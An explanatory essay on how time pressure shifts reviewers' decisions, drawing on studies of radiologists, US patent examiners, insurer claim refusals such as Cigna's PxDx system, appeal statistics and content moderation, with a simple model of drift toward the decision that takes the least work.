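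The method relies on near-random assignment. Patients get whichever radiologist is on duty when they arrive, so over many patients, radiologists at the same hospital should see about the same share of patients with pneumonia. For example, suppose radiologists A and B each read 1,000 X-rays. A diagnoses pneumonia in 64 patients and misses 5 cases, while B diagnoses it in 90 and misses 8. If each set of X-rays contains *N* real cases, A found *N* − 5 of them, so the other 69 − *N* diagnoses were false alarms. The same calculation gives 98 − *N* false alarms for B. *N* is unknown, but B has 29 more false alarms than A whatever its value.

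B therefore makes more false alarms and more misses. A lower threshold alone would increase false alarms but reduce misses, so B must have lower sensitivity.

Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those who made more diagnoses would miss fewer cases, so differences in skill had to be part of the explanation. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates to one at the 90th raised the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%. The same move along the range of diagnosis rates raised the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Their explanation is that a less skilled radiologist who considers a miss worse than a false alarm has good reason to diagnose on weaker evidence. If so, skill and threshold are linked, and a high diagnosis rate can be a sign of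 low skill.

The simple comparison shows a difference in skill only when one reviewer both diagnoses more patients and misses more cases. If B had diagnosed more patients and missed fewer cases, the two might have differed in threshold alone or in skill as well. Chan and colleagues needed a statistical model to estimate how much threshold and skill each contributed, and they also had to allow for pneumonia that began after the X-ray. The comparison could still help researchers study time pressure. If diagnoses and misses both rise on busy shifts, and the patients are otherwise similar, hurry has reduced sensitivity and not just moved the threshold.

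### Planted items

An organisation can also put items with known answers into the queue and record the reviewer's decisions. This measures false approvals directly, and it is efficient when bad items are rare. If 2% of items are bad, an auditor would have to recheck about 5,000 ordinary items to find 100 bad ones.

With known good items as well as bad ones, it is possible to calculate sensitivity separately from the threshold. The usual measure is *d*′, pronounced "d-prime":

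*d*′ = z(share of bad items rejected) − z(share of good items rejected)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The reviewer from the first section rejects 75% of bad items and 5% of good ones, which gives a *d*′ of 0.67 + 1.64, or about 2.3. With the lower threshold described there, the shares are 90% and 15%, and *d*′ is again about 2.3. A reviewer who rejected 90% of bad items and still only 5% of good ones would have a *d*′ of about 2.9.

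Planted items are hard to make representative. If they are too obvious, the test will overstate reviewers' accuracy on real work, and if reviewers learn to recognise them, it will measure how people behave when they know they are being tested. Planting many bad items also raises their prevalence, which can lower reviewers' threshold for flagging an item and make them catch more than they normally would. In Anthropic's test with a planted command, the catch rate was 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. That estimate is precise, but it may not hold for other kinds of command.

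### When the auditors are hurried too

The auditors who check reviewers' work also have limited time. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) says it sets its yearly number of audits partly by the resources available. In a 2021 report for the inspector general, the MITRE Corporation listed limits on audit time among the programme's problems.

A hurried audit can overcount or undercount false approvals. Suppose an auditor with the same skill and threshold as the reviewer in the first section's table rechecks all 936 approvals. The auditor would catch about 4 of the 5 bad items, but would also object to 5% of the 931 good ones, or about 47. The auditor would therefore report about 50 false approvals, ten times the true number. An auditor who tended to trust the original decision would report too few.

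Audits measure changes in the error rate more reliably than the error rate itself. Let *s* be the chance that an auditor marks a wrong decision as wrong, and *f* the chance of marking a right one as wrong. If the true error rate rises by 10 percentage points, the measured rate rises by 10 × (*s* − *f*). With *s* at 75% and *f* at 5%, that is 7 points. So even mediocre auditors can detect that decisions got worse after a cut in time, provided *s* and *f* stay the same, which is more likely if the auditors don't know which decisions came from the hurried period. The measured rise will be smaller if hurry causes mistakes that auditors also tend to overlook.

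An organisation short of audit time does better to audit fewer items properly. If the audit finds no errors, cutting the sample from 300 items to 100 raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to 3%. That added uncertainty is known, whereas rushing through all 300 introduces errors of unknown size.

Under time pressure, high agreement between reviewers is the weakest evidence of accuracy, because two hurried people who approve nearly everything will nearly always agree. Disagreements still reveal mistakes. Appeals add scrutiny that the reviewer had no time for, since the appellant's lawyers do much of the searching, but the people who appeal are an unrepresentative group and the appeals judges may be overloaded themselves. Planted items are the most reliable measure, because their correct answers are settled before the reviewer sees them. Later outcomes are reliable when they don't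 depend on another rushed judgement. A patent owner's decision to stop paying renewal fees doesn't depend on one, but a missed pneumonia is counted only if the next doctor recognises it.

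## Cutting the time budget: evidence from patent examiners

When the US patent office promotes an examiner, it usually cuts the time it allots for each application by 10 to 15%. The examiner keeps doing the same work, so researchers can test the effect of a smaller time budget by comparing the same person's decisions before and after the cut. Few other queues allow such a direct test.

### Searching, rejecting and counting

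A patent application describes an invention and sets out claims, which define what the applicant would own. Applicants must disclose any relevant earlier patents and publications they know of, but they have no duty to look for others. The examiner therefore runs a separate search.

An examiner can reject some applications without a search, for example those that fail to explain the invention properly. To reject a claim as not new, the examiner has to find one earlier document that covers the whole invention. To reject it as obvious, the examiner usually starts from a document that covers part of the invention, finds others that supply the rest, and explains why a person skilled in the field would have combined them. Obviousness rejections take the most time, and because applications are presumed valid, an examiner who runs out of time has to grant the patent.

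Examiners rarely grant a patent in their first decision. They usually reject some claims, the applicant narrows or defends them, and the examiner then allows the patent or issues a final rejection. After a final rejection, the applicant can still ask for another round, file a new application or appeal.

The office measures output in credits called counts, up to two per application. Until 2010 examiners earned them only at the first decision and at the end of the case, when they allowed the patent or the applicant gave up. Since then they have also earned part of the credit for final rejections and for interviews they initiate, according to Frakes and Wasserman's *Online Appendix to Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*. Examiners can spend longer on one application and make up the time on another, but the office wants the quota met every two weeks. (Bonuses added in 2011 greatly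 reduced the last-minute rush, as Frakes and Wasserman (2024) found.)

The quota implies a number of hours per application, which depends on the technology and on the examiner's grade on the General Schedule (GS), the federal pay scale. USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025) lists a factor for each grade, and the hours follow from it:

hours per application = hours for that technology at GS-12 ÷ grade factor

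The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) divides the base time for each application by a factor that rises with the examiner's grade, from 0.7 at GS-7 to 1.35 at GS-14. In the period that Frakes and Wasserman studied, a GS-12 examiner got 31.6 hours for an application on artificial intelligence, a GS-7 examiner got 45.1, and a GS-14 examiner got 23.4. The office had barely changed such allowances since 1976, apart from adding two hours to every application in 2010. That year, a junior examiner told consultants working for the office, "I'm essentially fighting for my life." USPTO has since revised the schedule and now lists about 19 to 35 hours before the adjustment for grade, depending on the technology. Examiners also get extra time for some applications, such as those with lengthy claims.

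### The same examiners with fewer hours

In their 2017 study, which earlier sections drew on, Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the cuts change decisions. They collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onward and concluded by July 2012, and used staff lists to find the grades of about 9,000 examiners. Of these applications, 68% became patents. They compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, so the results don't depend on whether the office tends to promote lenient people. They also controlled for changes that affected the whole office in a given year.

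The last two columns of this table show how many percentage points higher an examiner's grant rate was at each grade than at GS-7.

| Grade | Hours, compound tools (a simple field) | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate | Rise, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | | |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
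| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13 with partial signing authority | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Among the smaller group of examiners tracked from GS-7 to GS-14, the rise was 9.3 points. Frakes and Wasserman therefore put the effect of roughly halving the time at 9 to 19 percentage points. They estimate that the office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had a GS-7 examiner's hours.

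The examiners also appear to have searched less. On average, examiners found 54.5% of the earlier documents listed on a patent, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiner's share was 4 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. This is a crude measure of effort because it covers only applications that became patents. Obviousness also made up a smaller share of the grounds for rejection, down 4.4 percentage points from an average of 45%. Rejections for ineligible subject matter or lack of usefulness, which require no search, did not fall. If examiners had stopped caring, those rejections would probably have fallen too.

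The renewal figures are harder to interpret. Owners were 22 percentage points less likely to renew a patent at four years if the examiner was at GS-14 instead of GS-7, and 42 points less likely at eight years. Frakes and Wasserman attribute the decline to weaker additional patents granted at GS-14. But their estimates imply a grant rate of about 54% at GS-7 and 73% at GS-14, so only about a quarter of the patents at GS-14 are additional. Even if owners had abandoned all of these, the renewal rate would have fallen by at most about 26 points. The larger drop at eight years therefore means that either time pressure also weakened patents that examiners would have granted anyway, or the comparison reflects something besides time.

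### Separating time from experience and signing authority

Promotion usually comes with experience, which could itself make examiners more lenient. Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, found that more experienced examiners cited fewer earlier documents and granted more patents. Their sample was about 10,000 applications from a single month, so they were mostly comparing different examiners rather than the same examiners over time. Those who stay for decades may have been more lenient from the start.

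Frakes and Wasserman found the same pattern when they compared different examiners. When they followed the same examiners over time and allowed for grade, the grant rate rose by nearly 8 points by the second or third year, stayed there for a while and then fell back to its starting level by year 14. They could separate the effects of grade and experience because examiners wait different lengths of time for promotion. Examiners' grant rates jump when they reach GS-14, then decline, and by the ninth year are about 7 points below their level just after the promotion. If experience were making examiners lenient, the rate should keep rising. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to build better rejections, and that each promotion sets them back by giving them less time.

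The effects of promotion and experience are much harder to separate reliably at the lower grades. Only 16% of examiners stay at GS-7 for more than a year, so few gain much experience there without being promoted. The most junior examiners also seem to get slightly more applications from small companies and individuals, which suggests that assignment is not quite random at that level.

Signing authority is a more serious complication, because the last two promotions in the table reduce oversight as well as time. A senior colleague must approve a junior examiner's decisions, but an examiner with partial authority can issue first decisions alone, and one at GS-14 can sign everything. Signing authority cannot explain the whole increase in grant rates, since they also rose at the earlier promotions, when the formal rules on oversight stayed the same.

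The loss of a second reader may still explain some of the increase. In the version that allows for experience, the promotions up to GS-13 cut the hours by 39% and raised the grant rate by 5.0 points. The last two cut the hours by only another 15% but raised the grant rate by 5.8 points. This could be because a further cut does more harm when examiners are already short of time, or because they lose a second reader. Supervisors might also informally relax their checks at every promotion. Frakes and Wasserman reply that supervisors would then have to loosen their checks suddenly and tighten them again over the following years, which seems unlikely. The case that less time leads to more grants is strong, but it is less certain how much of the 9 to 19 points is due to time alone.

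### Drug patents and the European check

A higher grant rate means more mistakes only if examiners should have refused the additional patents. Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, checked this for drugs by looking at the European Patent Office's decisions on the same inventions. Its legal standards are similar, but it gives examiners more time and has them work in teams. When the two offices disagree, it is 3.4 times as common for the American office to grant and the European one to refuse as the reverse. European decisions are not always right, but European examiners' workload does not change when an American examiner is promoted.

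Drug companies seek patents on a drug's active ingredient and on secondary features, such as the dosage or whether the drug is a capsule or a cream. Secondary patents can keep cheaper generics off the market after the main patent expires. They are also harder to judge, because an examiner can search for a chemical structure directly but must search much more widely to decide whether a slow-release version of a known drug was obvious.

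Frakes and Wasserman compared patents on approved drugs that examiners issued in the year before a promotion with those they issued in the year after. For secondary patents, the share that the European office also allowed fell by 9.7 percentage points after promotion, against an overall average of 86%. For active-ingredient patents, it fell by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. One would expect this difference if examiners had enough time for the easier patents and too little for the harder ones. The samples are small, at 948 secondary patents and 162 active-ingredient patents.

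Agreement with the European office stayed low for several quarters, then returned to about its earlier level by the end of the year. Examiners may have adapted to the faster pace. But they may also have been especially careful before the promotion and relaxed afterwards, which would produce a temporary drop in agreement even if the hours had stayed the same.

Frakes and Wasserman give several reasons to think that time was the cause. If examiners had simply relaxed, the drop would presumably have appeared in active-ingredient patents too. The drop was smaller when the European office had acted first and the American examiner could have used its search report. Examiners who issued sounder patents were not promoted noticeably faster, so they had little reason to raise quality just to win promotion. After the American office gave all examiners two more hours in 2010, agreement from the European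 office rose for secondary patents but not for active-ingredient ones.

The 2010 evidence is valuable because it doesn't involve promotions. But in the same year the office also changed how examiners earn counts and how it appraises them, and either change could have affected the quality of their work.

The European comparison also covers only patents that the American office granted, so it cannot show whether examiners with more time would refuse more good applications too.

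### Busy examiners

An examiner's workload also varies within a grade. Shu, Tian and Zhan (2022), in *Patent quality, firm value, and investor underreaction*, counted how many patents each examiner issued in a year and treated those who issued more as busier. They compared patents that the same company received in the same year from busier and less busy examiners, using 699,475 patents issued to public companies between 1981 and 2010.

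A typical difference in examiner busyness, about 34 patents a year against an average of 69, was associated with 3.3% fewer citations by later patents. In 189 cases where someone had challenged a patent before the patent office's own board, the same difference was associated with a chance of complete failure roughly 4 percentage points higher, though this result was only just statistically significant. Shu and colleagues also followed individual examiners and found that the quality of their patents, by most measures, was lower in years when their output jumped.

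The weakness of this study is that it measures how busy examiners were by counting only the patents they issued. An examiner who becomes more lenient will issue more patents and look busier, even with the same number of applications to review. Shu and colleagues found that their count correlated strongly (0.74) with one that includes rejected applications, which is reassuring, but a jump in an examiner's output could still be partly due to greater leniency. Patents from busier examiners were also less likely to have a highly cited inventor. Working faster does not change who invented something, so this suggests that busy examiners let through more minor inventions, or that they had more of them to review.

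The two research teams interpret lawsuits in opposite ways. Shu and colleagues treat a lawsuit by the owner as a sign of a good patent, since nobody would pay to defend a worthless one, and found slightly fewer lawsuits over patents from busy examiners. Frakes and Wasserman treat lawsuits over drug patents as a sign of a bad patent, and found more of them after examiners were promoted. Both could be right, because makers of generic drugs in effect start most drug cases by challenging the patent. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of examination quality unless one knows who started them and why.

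### Do senior examiners just fix claims sooner?

Senior examiners may approve applications faster because they are better at the job. An experienced examiner who sees that a claim is slightly too broad can suggest narrower wording, get the applicant's consent and allow the patent at once. A junior examiner might send a rejection and wait months for the applicant to make the same change.

Charles deGrazia, Nicholas Pairolero and Mike Teodorescu made this case in a chapter of Wilson-deGrazia's *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics* (2019) and in a journal version, *Examination incentives, learning, and patent office outcomes* (2021). They found that senior examiners approve more often at the first decision mostly because they have learned to use these changes, called examiner's amendments, and that this doesn't lower the quality of examination. One test was whether claims narrowed as much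 through an amendment as after a rejection. But they also found that quality differed between junior examiners and those at GS-14, who handled about a third of the applications in Frakes and Wasserman's data.

The argument defends quick approvals well but explains little of the rise in grants. Frakes and Wasserman counted whether an application ever became a patent, after any number of rounds. An amendment that replaces a rejection and a reply gets the patent granted sooner without changing that outcome. It would raise the grant rate only by saving applications that their owners would otherwise have abandoned. Patents gained this way should be sound, but the European office agreed with fewer of the secondary drug patents granted after an examiner's promotion.

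The timing of the changes in the grant rate doesn't fit learning either. The rate jumps at promotion and later falls, but examiners learn gradually, so learning should raise it steadily between promotions. Amendments at the first decision also can't explain why obviousness made up a smaller share of rejections, because Frakes and Wasserman calculated that share only for applications that had received at least one rejection.

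Matcham, in *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination*, takes a more favourable view of the system as a whole, concluding from a model of the process that it screens applications relatively well, largely because examiners are well motivated. This is compatible with the evidence on promotions, since a motivated examiner with half the hours still has less time to find the document that would justify a rejection.

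### Would more hours pay for themselves?

The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in "Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office" (2001) that thorough examination may not be worth its cost. As Frakes and Wasserman summarise his argument, so few patents reach court that it may be cheaper to let judges deal with the bad ones than to study every application closely.

Frakes and Wasserman replied by estimating what would happen if examiners had 50% more time for secondary drug patents:

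- The office receives about 23,400 such applications a year, and the extra hours would cost about $20 million, or roughly $850 per application.
- The patents from one year that end up protecting approved drugs would otherwise lead to about 563 disputes fought only in federal court, counting each patent in a lawsuit separately.
- More time would prevent about 35% of those disputes, or 195.
- Each costs about $165,000 in present value, so the saving would be $32.2 million.

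The reform would therefore save more than it costs, but the margin is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the saving runs from $4.3 million to $46.5 million, and the lower end is far below the cost. To break even, the extra time would have to prevent about 22% of the disputes.

Lemley's argument could still hold for most other patents. About 39% of the secondary patents on approved drugs had been litigated, but owners had sued over fewer than 1% of the public companies' patents that Shu and colleagues studied. When lawsuits are that rare, preventing a third of them saves very little per application. However, a bad patent may also lead companies to pay for a licence to avoid a dispute, and customers may pay higher prices.

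For drugs, higher prices are by far the largest cost. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the additional time would bring generic competition forward by an average of 52 days per drug, excluding patents that litigation would have removed anyway. One year of more careful examination would save buyers about $3.9 billion. Most of this is money that drug companies would lose, so it is not a gain to society as a whole. The net gain from people being able to buy more medicine is about $90 million, still several times the cost of the additional examination time.

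Lower profits could also discourage research. The reform might lead to between 0.15 and 1.1 fewer new drugs, depending on which estimate of companies' response is right. Frakes and Wasserman do not claim to know whether that loss would outweigh the benefits. They make a good case that giving examiners extra hours for secondary drug patents would save more in legal costs than it would cost the office, but whether society would be better off depends on the value of drugs not yet developed.

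### Less time again: the fiscal 2026 plan

The patent office has recently moved in the opposite direction. Its appraisal plan for the fiscal year that began in October 2025 asks for more work in the same hours, as the USPTO slides show:

- For a "fully successful" rating, an examiner must now reach 100% of the assigned output, up from 95%.
- Examiners used to get an extra hour for an interview with the applicant. They now get one hour per application or continued examination, however many interviews they hold, unless a supervisor approves more.
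- They get an extra hour for reading the applicant's list of earlier documents once it reaches 50 references. The old threshold was 10 pages of lists.
- The grade factor at GS-15 rose from 1.35 to 1.45, which cuts the hours by about 7%.
- Applications whose claims another country's office has already found allowable earn 1.5 counts, down from 2.

A GS-14 examiner in the technologies with the largest time allowance could previously average about 27 hours per application and still be rated "fully successful". The limit is now about 26 hours. If the relationship that Frakes and Wasserman found still holds, a 5% cut would raise the grant rate by about 1 percentage point among examiners who had been working at the old minimum, and would have less effect on those who already exceeded 100%. The changes to credit for interviews and reading could increase the effect, especially on complicated applications.

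The plan also strengthens oversight, which could counter the effects of giving examiners less time. Supervisors must now do at least four in-depth reviews per examiner each quarter, up from two. They must also do a shorter check of every first decision by examiners with partial or full signing authority before it goes out. Such examiners handled about half of all applications in Frakes and Wasserman's data, so the checks add a lot of work for supervisors, and hurried checks may catch little. Quality now counts for 40% of an examiner's rating, up from 30%, but output also counts for 40%.

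The figures published so far mainly measure speed. The backlog fell about 10% between January 2025 and August 2026, but that does not show whether examiners are searching less or granting patents they would once have refused. The office's quality audits may not show this either, because auditors repeat the search on only some applications.

All the studies described above predate the plan, so none measures its effect on grant rates, searches or agreement with the European office. A before-and-after comparison would not be enough, because the office changed hours, oversight, training and search tools at about the same time. A more informative comparison would be between examiners who used to work at 95 to 99% of their target, and so had to speed up, and colleagues who were already above 100%. Grant rates could be available fairly soon, but the four-year renewals that Frakes and Wasserman used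 will not be available for patents issued under the plan until about 2030.

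## Drift toward the decision that takes the least work

Patent examiners with less time grant more patents, partly because a grant takes less work than a rejection. In queues where refusal takes less work, time pressure could produce more refusals. A simple model of the reviewer's choice predicts the direction and size of this drift.

### A threshold that moves with the queue

Suppose a reviewer has looked at an item and puts the chance that it is bad at *p*. The choice then depends on what each decision costs the reviewer:

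- *A* is the penalty the reviewer expects for approving a bad item, such as a reprimand or a bad conscience.
- *R* is the penalty the reviewer expects for rejecting a good one.
- *cA* and *cR* are the minutes of work that approval and rejection take.
- *k* is the value of a minute, in the same units as the penalties. It rises as the queue grows, because more items are waiting for that minute.

On average, approving costs *pA* + *k* × *cA*, and rejecting costs (1 − *p*)*R* + *k* × *cR*. Rejecting costs less when *p* is above this threshold:

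*p*\* = (*R* + *k*(*cR* − *cA*)) / (*A* + *R*)

Suppose *A* is 10, *R* is 2, and a rejection takes one minute longer because the reviewer has to write out the reasons. On a quiet day, with *k* at 1, the threshold is (2 + 1)/12, or 0.25. When the queue is long and *k* is 4, it is (2 + 4)/12, or 0.5. The reviewer now approves an item with a 40% chance of being bad, which they would have rejected on the quiet day. In the last column of the table, approval takes the extra minute instead.

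| Value of a minute (*k*) | Threshold if rejecting takes a minute longer | Threshold if approving takes a minute longer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 (rejects everything) |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 (rejects everything) |
| 10 | 1 (approves everything) | 0 (rejects everything) |

A reviewer stops judging items and always takes the easy decision once the work it saves outweighs the penalty for getting it wrong. For this reviewer, the penalty is 10 for a wrong approval and 2 for a wrong refusal. If refusal is the easy decision, the reviewer will therefore start refusing every item at a much smaller saving in work than if approval were the easy decision.

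The model also predicts that drift will show up in doubtful items. As *k* goes from 1 to 4 in the middle column, the reviewer still rejects an item that is 90% likely to be bad and approves one that is 10% likely to be bad. A study that tested reviewers only on clear cases could therefore miss the effect.

The easiest decision varies by queue. For a patent examiner it is approving the application, and a disability judge usually has to write more to refuse benefits than to award them.

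Saving a minute matters much more as a queue nears capacity. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) modelled a team that checks AI-written drafts. They use a standard queueing formula in which the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's time that incoming work takes up. Other things equal, the wait is four times as long when the team is busy 80% of the time as when it is busy half the time, and nine times as long at 90%. They conclude that it is rational for reviewers in a congested queue to let more drafts through unchecked and spend less time on those they do check. This conclusion comes from the mathematical model, not from observing real reviewers.

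A reviewer with a long queue is right to do less work on each item if the penalties for errors match the harm they cause. But reviewers and their employers often bear only a small part of that harm. When an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a blood test, for example, the patient may have to pay the bill.

### Insurance claims: how refusal became the cheap decision

At the insurer Cigna, approving small claims used to be cheaper than refusing them, but refusal later became the cheaper decision. Former executives told ProPublica that before that, refusing a claim on medical grounds could cost a few hundred dollars, because staff had to enter it, a nurse screened it and a doctor reviewed it.

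More than a decade ago, Cigna introduced a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software checks the procedure on a bill against the diagnoses for which Cigna covers it. If they match, it pays the bill. Otherwise, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, who can refuse it with an electronic signature. One former Cigna doctor said it took about 10 seconds to refuse 50 claims.

Cigna once paid all claims without review for a test of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and sweating. In a 2014 presentation, the company estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. It added the test to the list. Refusing those claims by hand would have cost a few hundred dollars each, more than the refusals saved.

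This fits the model well, since making refusals less work turned approvals into refusals. When Cigna paid every claim unread, its mistakes were false approvals, but signing refusals in batches makes false rejections possible. Managers redesigned the work, however, so the case is better evidence about how an organisation sets its threshold than about which decision a hurried doctor tends to make.

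The doctors had some reason to work fast, because Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard listing how many PxDx cases they had handled. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would take about 40 hours at the average of 1.2 seconds per claim that ProPublica reported. Cigna says its doctors have no incentive to deny claims. Even if that is true, signing the refusals is the fastest way for a doctor to clear many cases.

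Cigna also says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that its refusals make up less than 1% of the company's claims. Patients have already had the treatment, and their doctors can resubmit a bill with a corrected diagnosis code and get paid automatically. In a 2025 court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a refusal.

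Neither ProPublica's figures on speed nor Cigna's figures on claims paid and refused show what share of refusals were wrong. If the software's mismatches were correct grounds for refusal 95% of the time, a doctor who signed everything unread would be wrong 5% of the time, which would mean 15,000 mistakes in the 300,000 refusals that ProPublica counted over two months. The number could be much higher if many of the mismatches were coding errors, although doctors' offices could fix some of those themselves.

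The courts have not settled the matter either. In March 2025, Dale Drozd, a federal judge in California, allowed part of a proposed class action over Cigna's PxDx software to proceed (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). At that stage a judge decides only whether a claim is plausible. The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide whether a treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using the software, but Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He dismissed the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves because they had not shown which terms of their plans entitled them to the money.

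By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two remaining plaintiffs and Cigna proposed to file their arguments between October 2026 and March 2027 on whether the case can be a class action. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. Whether the doctors' reviews were adequate was therefore still an open question, and the evidence in these cases may eventually show how long the reviews took.

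### Appeals as a penalty for wrong refusals

Appeals could discourage careless refusals only if enough people file them. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. By contrast, members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private insurance for people on Medicare) appealed about one in five prior authorization refusals and won about 80% of those appeals, according to figures that a congressional committee chair cited in 2023 and ProPublica reported. PxDx refusals usually involve a few hundred dollars for a treatment the patient has already had, so patients have less reason to appeal.

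Few people would put much effort into fighting a $350 bill, but Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, did. Cigna had refused to pay for a blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, has published refusal and appeal rates for much larger groups. The 2024 figures below come from its *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) and *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The 2025 figures come from a later KFF analysis, which Becker's Payer Issues summarises in *Where prior authorization stands*. Marketplace plans are those people buy through the federal website HealthCare.gov,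 and Medicaid is public insurance for people on low incomes.

| Type of decision | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace claims after treatment, 2024 | 19% | under 1% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2025 | 12% | few | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care prior authorization, 2025 | 14% | few | 47% |
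| Marketplace prior authorization, 2025 | 18% | few | 43% |

The two Medicare Advantage rows don't show a trend, because the 2025 figures come from a separate set of reports by the largest insurers.

If an appeal takes an insurer an hour to handle, each refusal in Medicare Advantage creates about seven minutes of later work on average, at the 2024 appeal rate. That could be enough to make a careful first decision worthwhile. In Marketplace plans, people appealed only about 0.3% of refusals, so each refusal creates about 11 seconds of later work on average, and the prospect of an appeal gives the insurer almost no reason to take more care.

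Insurers reversed on appeal about 9% of all Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024 and about 0.1% of all refused Marketplace claims. These figures are the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate of appeals. The true error rates could be much higher, since most people who were wrongly refused may not have appealed. They could also be lower because, as KFF points out, some appeals succeed only when the doctor sends documents missing from the original request.

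These figures don't show that hurry causes wrong refusals, because the reports don't connect refusals with reviewers' workloads and many refusals involve no medical judgement. Medical necessity made up only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for refusing in-network Marketplace claims (those from doctors and hospitals under contract with the insurer), while administrative problems made up 25%.

### Adjusters' caseloads

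The best test would compare the payments the same claims adjusters made when they had many files and when they had few, and check which payments were correct. The caseload studies described here don't do this.

Claims Journal's *Advocacy-Based Models, Analytics Highlight Best Practices Used by Successful Workers’ Comp Firms* (2016) reports that several managers considered 100 to 120 files per adjuster ideal in workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injuries at work. They said the right number depends on how complex the claims are. After a study of workers' compensation, the Vermont Department of Financial Regulation advised the state against setting a maximum caseload and recommended requiring adjusters to answer inquiries within ten days.

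The one randomised trial, *Work Incapacity and Treatment Costs After Severe Accidents*, followed accident insurance cases for six years. Some people got a case manager with about 35 cases, and others got a claims specialist with about 100. Even very experienced case managers did no better than the claims specialists. But the trial measured how long people were unable to work and what their treatment cost, so a specialist who paid the wrong amount could still have had a good result. The case managers also worked differently, with more authority to make decisions, so the trial did not isolate the effect of caseload.

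Better evidence comes from courts. Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, studied a natural experiment in Israel, where six senior registrars joined the magistrates' courts in two of six districts in 2012. The appointments substantially reduced the number of civil cases per judge in those districts, for reasons unrelated to the judges' performance. The judges put more effort into each case, and plaintiffs won more often.

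If finding for a plaintiff takes more work than dismissing a claim, the higher success rate in the two districts that received extra staff fits the model, which predicts less drift toward the easier decision as workload falls. The plaintiff has to prove the case, and a judge who finds for the plaintiff usually has to work out an amount as well. But a higher success rate doesn't by itself mean that the judges' decisions were more accurate, and with only two districts receiving the extra staff, some other local change could have contributed. Overloaded insurance adjusters may plausibly underpay, since claimants, like plaintiffs, are asking for money, but the direct evidence for this is very thin.

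### Content moderation and the cost of escalation

The Indian moderators in Tania Chatterjee's study had only 15 to 20 seconds for each post, so even small differences in work could matter. If removing a post requires choosing the rule it broke from a menu, and this takes five seconds, it uses at least a quarter of that time. A moderator in doubt then has a reason to leave the post up if that takes only one click. If both decisions take one click, the model predicts no drift toward either.

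Many moderators can also escalate a post to a specialist, which usually takes longer than a click. Suppose leaving a post up and removing it take equally long, escalating it takes one extra minute, and the specialist is always right. With the same penalties as before and a penalty of *k* for the extra minute, a moderator should escalate when *k* is below both 10*p* (the expected penalty for leaving the post up) and 2(1 − *p*) (the expected penalty for removing it).

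At *k* = 1, the moderator escalates posts that have between a 10% and a 50% chance of breaking the rules. This range shrinks as *k* rises and disappears above about *k* = 1.7. In general, escalation stops once its cost exceeds *AR*/(*A* + *R*). The moderator then removes every post with more than a 17% chance of breaking the rules and leaves the others up. A moderately busy queue can therefore end escalation without changing the balance between removing posts and leaving them up, so managers who watch only the removal rate could miss the change.

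The prediction reverses if escalating is the quickest option. Moderators would then escalate too many posts, and the backlog would move to the specialists. Leaving difficult posts for someone else, as some of Chatterjee's moderators did, takes even less work if nobody checks who skipped them.

Accuracy targets can limit drift, but they don't always penalise the easy decision. If a moderator has to get 95% of posts right and only 4% of them break the rules, leaving every post up meets the target. If 30% break the rules, doing so falls far short. An overall accuracy target therefore works much better in queues where violations are common.

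The European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to let users contest moderation decisions, has produced far more data on reversals. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that in the law's first two years, platforms overturned about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested through the platforms' own complaint systems. That is nearly 50 million reversals, so platforms make a very large number of mistakes.

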